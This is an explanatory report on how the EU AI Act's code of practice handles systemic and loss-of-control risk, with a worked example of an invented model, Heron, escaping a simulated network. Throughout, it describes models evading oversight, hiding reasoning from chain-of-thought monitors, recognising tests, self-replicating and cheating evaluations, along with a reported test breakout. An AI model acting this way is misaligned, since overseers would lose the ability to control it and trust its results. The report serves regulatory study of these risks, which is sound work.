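The changes gave companies less paperwork and more freedom over method, but made the rules on serious incidents stricter. The biggest loss was probably in public scrutiny. In December the chairs had wanted companies to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and of the reports on each model, as many already did. The change in March made it easier for a company to publish less than before.

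The chairs also removed the performance indicators from the second draft. One had counted the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's abilities during tests. The chairs decided that companies could satisfy such measures without making a model safer. Removing them was sensible, but it left more to the judgement of companies and the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the chairs stressed that they had to balance clear commitments with flexibility to adapt as technology changed.

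Security requirements became less explicit between March and July. The third draft required companies to meet at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The chairs took this to mean protecting unreleased model weights from well-resourced non-state groups and from human or AI insiders. According to Campos, the final text requires essentially the same level without naming it. In October 2023, Bengio and his co-authors had wanted the most dangerous future models to be secure even against hackers working for a state.

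The third draft contained 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final text has 10. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, so their number is a poor guide to how strict the code is. For example, outside assessment was a separate commitment in March and became part of the rules on evaluating models in July. The ban on retaliation became part of a measure on a company's risk culture.

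### A survey of 76 experts

While the chairs were drafting, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts which safety measures would work. Their paper, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, is dated 14 November, the day the first draft of the code came out, and appeared in December. Risto Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for the rules. Bommasani was a co-author, but the work began before he joined the code's drafters and was separate from the code.

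The researchers collected 37 possible measures from the literature and reduced them to 27, partly through a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks and discrimination, and 76 took part. The experts rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

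The table compares some of the most popular measures with the third draft of the code. The percentages are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Reports to authorities required |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | A promise not to retaliate |
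| Safety audits by outsiders before release | 62–87% | Required, with exceptions |
| Danger limits, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% | Limits required, but each company sets its own |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put outside audits among their ten preferred measures. The survey therefore supports the code's general direction, but not always the chairs' version of a measure. For instance, the experts rated limits that a regulator or standards body would set, and a company that sets its own limits can choose lenient ones.

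At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, but this doesn't refute the complaint that there were too few qualified evaluators. Uuk and colleagues had told the experts to choose "not feasible" if science could not yet support a measure, and to assume that companies would carry out each measure well under a competent regulator. Those assumptions exclude most of the practical difficulties that the chairs were trying to solve.

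The sample also leaned towards people already worried about AI. About 29 of the 76 specialised in AI safety, and only about six worked in industry, a much smaller share than among those invited. Loss of control was not among the four risks surveyed, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the measures Bengio and his colleagues wanted for it. Outside audits might catch a model that helps with weapons but miss one that hides its abilities.

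### Objections to the drafts

Rights groups complained that the chairs had treated discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights as secondary. Benifei, Artigas and other lawmakers who had worked on the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission in March 2025. The chairs answered in the third draft that these risks were serious but that other rules dealt with them better, including data protection law, the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

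The chairs had a good legal argument, because lawmakers had limited systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The practical argument was weaker, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems, since postponed, fall mainly on the company that builds a product, and that company may be unable to correct a biased model inside it.

Companies objected that the code went beyond the Act. The chairs conceded some of this. They dropped a requirement to record how many businesses and people used a model, because the Act did not require all providers to do so, and they cited a legal basis for each commitment. They kept outside assessment, where the objection was strongest. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but not by outsiders, and Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an option.

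The best defence of requiring outside assessment is that the Act demands state-of-the-art evaluation, and a developer in a hurry to release a model is not the best judge of its own tests. The chairs could also reply that a company that disliked the requirement did not have to sign the code, but this defence is weaker because proving compliance in another way takes time and legal advice.

The US government also criticized the code in a letter in spring 2025. Hersey (2025) reports in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* that Bengio said the drafters should take the criticism as helpful suggestions for improving the code. He also called the drafting process "exemplary". His reply was tactful, but it did not address whether the American objections were right. The drafters had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the US government, since the code needed the signatures of companies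 such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Critics questioned why model providers had private workshops with the chairs when everyone else had to use the working groups. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that providers were the code's main addressees. It had also promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants.

Minutes let other participants see what companies had asked for, but do not give them the same chance to persuade the chairs. If 250 members of a working group each spoke for two minutes, the meeting would last more than eight hours, so most people had to rely on written comments. The drafters needed technical information that only the companies had, but the companies could also refuse to sign the code, which gave their objections a weight that a rights group's could not have.

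Despite their access, the companies did not get everything they wanted, as outside assessment and the longer record-keeping show. The first draft listed loss of control as a risk that every signatory would have to manage, and it remained on the list in the final code.

### What the chairs wanted from the Commission

When the final code appeared, the nine people responsible for its safety chapter issued a statement. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They also asked for an updated compute threshold. According to Campos, the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26 FLOP.

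They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. They also asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because existing law left gaps. The code could not create the review process or the channel itself, because it binds only its signatories.

Their greatest concern was whether the AI Office could enforce the rules. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute had used both to recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it had no regulation to enforce. The chairs thought the AI Office's staff were exceptional but too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following the latest developments in AI.

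## What the code of practice requires on loss of control

The final Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's brief requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risks into a procedure companies can follow. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a company identifies its model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again.

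The company describes how it manages risk across its models in a framework, and explains how it dealt with a particular model in a model report. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and that signing it is voluntary.

### The four risks

Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

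- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, particularly over long conversations and where people cannot tell that it is happening.
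- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

The first three risks mostly involve someone using a model as a tool, so a company can reduce them by training the model to refuse certain requests or by choosing its customers carefully. Those measures help much less with loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but they judge for themselves whether their model poses any. A company must define measurable levels of danger in advance for the four listed risks, but it can use different criteria for the others if such levels don't suit the risk.

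### How the chairs defined loss of control

The chairs describe the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that people can still switch off but cannot retrain would meet the definition.

The word "reliably" makes the standard fairly demanding. A shutdown command that works 95% of the time would leave about 50 of 1,000 copies of a model running.

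The chairs then list what might lead to loss of control: a model that has different aims from the people using it, reasons about itself, copies or improves itself, deceives people, resists changes to its goals, seeks power, or develops other AI systems on its own. This list gives the AI Office a much better basis than Recital 110 for asking whether a company has looked for the problem.

One danger described in the October 2023 paper fits this definition poorly. If companies and armies gradually hand over authority to keep up with their rivals, people might still be able to shut down any single model, but doing so could be too damaging. The chairs defined the risk in terms of "a model", so a company could reasonably conclude that this gradual dependence on many models falls outside it.

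Another difficulty is that the definition doesn't distinguish between degrees of loss of control, so it could cover both an agent that ignores an instruction for ten minutes and a model that spreads across the internet. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that policymakers must act without a shared, usable understanding of what loss of control means. Its researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore set out different degrees in a report.

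### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The chairs ask companies to consider three kinds of cause: capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For example, a model that could copy itself is less worrying if it never tries to, and any attempt will fail if it cannot reach another computer.

These are the items most relevant to loss of control:

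| Kind | Item | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Autonomy and long-term planning | It can finish a long task without somebody directing each step |
| Capability | Adaptive learning | It can pick up new kinds of task as it goes |
| Capability | Self-reasoning | It knows things about itself and its situation, including whether somebody is testing it |
| Capability | Evading oversight | It can hide its actions from people or monitoring software |
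| Capability | Self-replication and self-improvement | It can copy itself, make itself more capable or change the software around it |
| Capability | Automating AI research | It can do the work of developing other models |
| Propensity | Misalignment | It does something people did not intend, or disregards their values |
| Propensity | Resistance to goal modification | It tries to stop people from changing its aims |
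| Propensity | Power-seeking | It gathers more money, access or influence than its task needs |
| Propensity | Lawlessness | It ignores legal duties that would bind a person in the same position |
| Propensity | Collusion | It cooperates with other AI systems in ways people do not want |
| Affordance | Tools and computing power | It can use software, other models, extra processors or physical equipment |
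| Affordance | Little human oversight | Few people check or approve what it does |
| Affordance | Weak security | Its weights are easy to copy or steal, or its safeguards are easy to remove |
| Affordance | Poor explainability | Nobody can work out why it acted as it did |

The full list has 37 items, including bias, false statements and the number of users.

### A framework for an imagined model

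Suppose a developer in Utrecht has signed the code and is training Heron, its first model above 10^25 FLOP. Heron will be an agent that writes and runs software for customers. The company notifies the Commission on 2 March.

It must then finish its framework within four weeks, by 30 March, and in any case at least two weeks before Heron goes on sale. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company can use a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR based it mainly on the chapter but warns that it may not fully comply.

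The most important part of the framework is its risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the company defines in advance. For each of the four risks, the company must base its tiers on a model's capabilities, and it may add other measures, such as what the model tends to do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

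For loss of control, the Utrecht company decides to measure whether a model can copy itself out of a simulated company network. To do this, the model must obtain its own weights, find another computer, install itself there and keep running.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete some of the steps in most attempts | Isolated test environments and a log of everything the model does |
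| 2 | Complete every step in at least 10% of attempts | Software that monitors the model and can stop it, human approval for network access, and tighter control of the weights |
| 3 | Complete every step undetected in at least 10% of attempts | None that the company considers sufficient, so it stops training and does not release the model |

The company, not an official, chose these figures and explained its reasons in the framework. One of its older, smaller models has reached tier 1, and the company expects to have a model at tier 2 within 6 to 18 months.

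### From scenarios to a risk estimate

The company runs short automated tests while training Heron. It has chosen to run them each time the training compute doubles, but it could have picked other points, such as fixed dates. It must complete a full assessment before putting Heron on the market.

Loss of control is automatically on the list of risks, so staff move on to writing scenarios. In one, a customer asks Heron to keep an online service running at all times. Heron works out that the service would be more dependable if copies of itself ran on servers nobody else could switch off. Staff also look at evidence from outside the company, such as research papers, forecasts and records of incidents with similar models.

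Next, they test Heron. The chairs expect state-of-the-art methods and suggest that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The testers should have a version of Heron with as few safeguards as possible and be able to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They must try to bring out Heron's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

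The company runs two experiments, the first to measure Heron's capability to escape and the second to measure its propensity to do so. In the first, testers tell Heron to copy itself out of the simulated network, and it succeeds in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. In the second, they give it 200 ordinary jobs that each include a chance to escape, which they don't mention, and it never takes one.

Finally, the company estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The chairs allow estimates in words as well as numbers, so the company can write "unlikely" and "critical" without giving a probability. Requiring any estimate was still an advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that companies had usually compared test scores with capability limits without estimating the risk itself.

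### When the model reaches a tier

Heron's 7% success rate is below the 10% at which tier 2 begins, but the company must add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that fail. It treats a tier as reached at half the stated figure, which puts Heron in tier 2. This is sensible because 14 successes in 200 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 11%.

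A company whose model reaches a tier can continue only once it has the safeguards for that tier. The chairs applied this rule to a model's further development and use as well as its sale, so the company has to consider whether it can safely keep working with Heron internally.

The company postpones the launch. Engineers set up a second AI model to watch Heron's actions and chain of thought and to stop it if necessary. They also require a person to approve any network access. The code's security rules treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. The company therefore keeps a register of every copy of Heron's weights, runs Heron in an isolated environment and checks its training data for tampering.

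The company then repeats the cycle. When told again to escape, Heron gets out undetected in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%, which is below the 5% at which tier 3 begins with the safety margin included. The company judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases Heron, at first only to customers it has vetted.

A more cautious company might have set tier 3 at 1% and kept Heron off the market on the same evidence. Both companies could be following the code, as long as they could justify their tiers.

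If Heron had escaped undetected in 20 attempts, it would have reached tier 3, and the framework would have required the company to stop training and withhold the model. The company could have resumed after developing better safeguards and repeating the assessment. It would have had to explain its decision to the AI Office but would not have needed the office's permission.

### Who is responsible inside the company

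The chairs did not say which person in a company should decide that a risk is acceptable. The model report only has to describe how the company made the decision. But Commitment 8 requires companies to divide up four responsibilities, and suggests who might take each one:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Managing the risks from each model ("ownership") | Executives who run the business, such as the head of research or head of product |
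| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
| Checking that the system works ("assurance") | An internal audit team, with outside help where appropriate |

The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret these rules. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. It examines the rules' wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for companies.

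This division matters in a case like Heron's because the head of research, who is responsible for managing Heron's risks, may also be under pressure to release it before a competitor's model. A separate risk officer can challenge the test results or the safety margin. However, Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto, so the protection depends on whether the board listens to the officer.

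The commitment also includes promoting a healthy risk culture. Two signs of this are that staff can challenge decisions and that the company does not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. The chairs offered these as examples, which makes them harder to enforce than separate promises.

### The model report and outside evaluators

The company should send the AI Office its model report on Heron by the day Heron is released. If officials think the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials will have seen the framework earlier, but they may not learn why the company considers Heron safe until customers are already using it.

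The report must justify the company's decision in detail and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company also describes its plans for developing Heron over the next six months, and any use of Heron to develop, oversee or test other models.

This is close to the safety case that Bengio, Hinton and Russell asked for, except that the company assesses its own safety case before release.

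The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes Heron more capable. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

The public will see much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) thought this would significantly reduce public scrutiny. AI Frontiers viewed the summaries more favourably, because several companies had not published any safety framework.

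Outside evaluators normally test Heron before release. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to its chain of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules.

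The code requires that an independent evaluator not depend financially on the company. The chairs did not explain how this applies to a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer.

### Reporting an incident

The deadline for a first report depends on what happened, and normally runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
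| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

Suppose a copy of Heron that the company uses for its own research transfers its weights to a rented server. Staff discover this on 3 November, so they must report it to the AI Office by 8 November. They must then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

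If the isolated environment had blocked the transfer, the incident would have been a near miss, and the five-day deadline would not have applied. The company might still have had to update its model report, but only if it thought the attempt seriously undermined its case for Heron's safety. This is a weakness in the rules on loss of control, because a failed escape may be the best warning of a successful one.

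*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its models broke out of a test, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. AI Frontiers sees a larger gap in the code, which it believes does not cover models that companies use only for their own research.

### Self-regulation under supervision

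The company makes most of the decisions in this procedure:

| Step | What the company decides | What the AI Office does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Its tiers, safeguards and safety margin | Receives the framework |
| Identifying risks | Which risks to add to the four | Can supply information that the company must consider |
| Testing | Which tests to run and how to score them | Can ask for more samples |
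| Judging the risk | Whether it is acceptable | Has no vote |
| Release | When to release the model, and to whom | Receives the model report |
| Incidents | Whether an event is serious enough to report | Receives the reports |

This looks much like self-regulation under supervision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, complains that the office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little power over. Companies justify criteria they set themselves, and they can present a value judgement as a technical method.

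Martino Lena's first example comes from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the task as completed, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This was a cautious choice, but OpenAI's report did not distinguish it from a purely technical one.

The same choice could decide Heron's tier. Suppose that 20 of its 186 failed escape attempts were refusals. Heron's score is 7% if the company counts them as failures but 17% if it counts them as successes, which is enough to reach tier 2 without any safety margin. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, so that officials and outsiders can compare them.

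Companies must, however, set their tiers in advance. CSET considers this critical because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. That slightly overstates the effect, since a company can update its framework. But it must record how and why it did so and send the new version to the AI Office, which would make a convenient last-minute change hard to hide.

The chairs also required state-of-the-art methods in many parts of the code. If one developer finds a better way to test for self-replication, its competitors will find it hard to defend using an older, easier test.

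Since August 2026, the AI Office has also had the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. CSET says signatories to the code are presumed to comply with the Act, but according to the code's statement of objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Officials can therefore decide that a company's tiers are too lenient.

The chairs' July 2025 statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, does not directly address the charge of self-regulation. Its nearest answer is that the code is only one part of a wider system, and that the AI Office must keep issuing guidance on new developments. This is reasonable, but it means that the quality of supervision matters at least as much as the code's text.

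AI Frontiers would like regulators to eventually set explicit risk limits, as they do in aviation. The US aviation authority accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could show this through flying alone, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from what they know about an aircraft's parts and how those parts fail. AI researchers know far less about how a model could escape control, so a similar limit for AI would be very hard to apply.

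### Whether anyone can measure loss of control

The procedure works best for capabilities. Testers can tell a model to copy itself, count how often it succeeds, and repeat the test on the next model. The result is inexact and depends on how closely the simulated network resembles a real one, but it gives the company a usable warning. In Heron's case, it led to better safeguards before release.

It is much harder to measure how often a model will try to escape when nobody has told it to. Heron took none of its 200 opportunities, but a model that tried to escape in 1.5% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. If customers gave Heron a million jobs a month with similar opportunities, a 1.5% rate would mean 15,000 escape attempts a month. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without an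 attempt.

Even that calculation holds only if Heron behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Suppose it recognised 160 of the 200 jobs as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 40 would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and they could not rule out a rate of about 7%. The company would probably not know how many tests Heron had recognised.

*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review by miclchen, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. The report also concluded that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and treats its count as a minimum because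 its detection software may miss some cases.

Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to find out whether it suspects it is being tested or is planning something it should not do. The chairs relied on this in several places, and Heron's monitor depends on it too. But several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

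One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although they still struggled to do this over very long texts.

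Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. The measures behind this forecast are imperfect, since a model that can hide its reasoning will not necessarily do so. But they give a company less reason to be reassured by a chain of thought that looks harmless.

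The chairs gave a less readable chain of thought as an example of a change to describe in the model report, but they did not say that a company must hold back a model when this happens. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and released the model anyway, with its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

That decision points to a limit of tiers based on capabilities. As long as models cannot copy themselves or evade a monitor, a low capability score is good evidence of safety. Once most leading models can do these things, a company has to argue that its model is not inclined to do them, or that its safeguards would stop it. Both arguments are harder to test, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

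Comparing companies is also difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' evaluations of biological risk were hard to compare because they used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Biologists agree on many of the steps in making a pathogen, but researchers have no similar agreement about how a loss of control would unfold, so two companies' tiers for it may have little in common.

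The procedure's best defence is that it places the burden of proof on the company, which must show that the risk is acceptable and allow for the weaknesses of its tests. If the company cannot tell whether Heron behaves well only when watched, that uncertainty should count against release. One of the code's recitals supports this reading by citing the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But the chairs set no point at which uncertainty alone must stop a release, so the company decides how much uncertainty is acceptable. The AI Office can disagree and run its own evaluation, although a model that can detect the company's tests may also detect the office's.

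## Signatures, enforcement and new appeals, July 2025 to December 2026

The code of practice is voluntary, so its effect depended first on which companies signed it. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

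### Reasons for signing and refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, at least for the code's rule on outside testing.

xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules overreached. This was nearly the reverse of what several industry groups had wanted in 2023, when they accepted transparency duties and opposed extra ones for the most capable models. The likely explanation is that frontier developers already ran many of the safety tests, whereas copyright commitments could limit the data they train on.

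Meta still has to obey the Act, and it has to persuade officials that its own methods are adequate. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which gives them more certainty and less paperwork.

Mistral's signature is the most striking, because Mensch and Cédric O had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. Mistral also joined a public appeal that July to postpone the rules, so its signature does not show that the company had come to like them.

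### The calls to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Siemens, Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They complained that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*.

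The executives had a fair point about timing, since the duties for general-purpose models were due to start in 30 days and the chairs had not yet delivered the code that would explain them. But the code was about ten weeks late, which is a weak reason for a two-year delay.

Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, co-signed a letter in which AI experts asked von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the code, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter*. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission declined to offer a general grace period. The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025 as planned.

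The companies got part of what they wanted a year later, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The table shows the new dates for high-risk systems, from Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), alongside what happened to the rules for models.

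| Rules | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as sorting CVs | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |

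Companies therefore gained 16 months for the listed uses and a year for the products, but no extra time for models. The omnibus also extended the AI Office's oversight to some AI systems, including some that run on general-purpose models inside large online platforms and search engines.

Amnesty International and eight other groups had urged lawmakers to reject the omnibus, which they said weakened the Act and hard-won protections for fundamental rights. They were mainly concerned with the rules on how AI is used. The outcome was much better for Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had warned about the models themselves. By August 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules for models, including those that France, Germany and Italy had tried to remove, but the rules for most companies with high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

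### What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026

Providers had to meet their duties for a year before the Commission could punish a breach, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This gave providers and the Commission time to prepare, but a provider that ignored the rules faced little risk of punishment during that year.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to be used in sequence, with fines alongside them. The invented developer in Utrecht, whose model Heron escaped undetected from a simulated network in 1.5% of attempts, can illustrate them. Suppose officials doubt that figure.

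1. They demand information. The company has to hand over its test records and other documents, and can be fined for sending nothing or for misleading answers.
2. If the documents are not enough, officials evaluate Heron themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including its source code.
3. If they find a serious problem, they can require the company to add safeguards. They can also restrict Heron's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

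The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. If the Utrecht company had a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million, or 3%. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small developers, though the Commission can always set a lower fine.

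The Commission adopted detailed rules for these proceedings on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen. A draft from the spring let officials take interim measures against a serious risk before finishing an investigation. It also let them order a provider to switch off any logging that could reveal how they were testing its model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed both provisions, arguing that a provider that could watch the Commission's tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

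Neither provision helps if a model can detect on its own that it is being tested. To test such a model, officials would need conditions that look like ordinary use, and people who know how to create them.

### A unit of about 36 people

Days before the enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that 38 people worked in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole AI Office. Stan's figure probably refers to the same safety team, counted on a different date.

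A year earlier, the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act. The office had 38 people in the safety unit and, if all its staff worked on the Act, 73% of the 200. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people.

These staff numbers look less hopeless given how few companies the team would oversee. The chairs expected 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk rules, which would give the safety team between two and eight people per provider. That might be enough to read a model report closely and ask good questions about it, but it is very few for repeating the company's tests, particularly as a provider may release several models a year.

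The office can also draw on outside advisers. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models and advising on how to evaluate them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can help officials judge a test but cannot replace full-time staff.

The office has so few people that the order of its work matters. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The European Commission named loss of control among the risks in its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, although the Act mentions it only in a recital.

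### The letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen

In July 2026 Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed an open letter about how the Commission should use its new powers. They sent it to von der Leyen and to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology. Researchers, academics and civil society groups organised it, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director, Federico Faroldi, also signed. SaferAI was one of the organisers.

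They mainly demanded that the Commission make full use of its powers over general-purpose models with systemic risk. They asked it to act "with confidence and resolve", and wrote that "the credibility of the entire regime" depended on penalties in appropriate cases. They did not ask for new duties or powers.

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, explained the timing to Soares. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted the request on record before the first decisions so that it would not come across as criticism after the fact. Because the office had so few enforcement staff, she wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

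The signatories had reason to think officials might hesitate. The Commission had recently announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". Most of the leading model developers are American, so a fine under the AI Act could easily provoke the same reaction. A Commission official told Soares the office planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

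There is also a reasonable case for patience. No court has yet ruled on most of the Act's terms, and a ruling that overturned an early fine would also affect enforcement for years. An office of this size could spend much of its time defending one badly chosen case. The letter partly allows for this, because its signatories wanted penalties only where appropriate, and demands for information carry much less legal risk. Neither von der Leyen nor Virkkunen is known to have replied publicly to the letter.

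In November 2023, Bengio and Russell were asking for enforceable duties. By the time of the 2026 letter they had them, but feared that nobody would apply them. The earlier letters relied heavily on arguments about the burden on small companies, whereas the 2026 letter was about the few models with systemic risk, which is closer to the two scientists' October 2023 paper.

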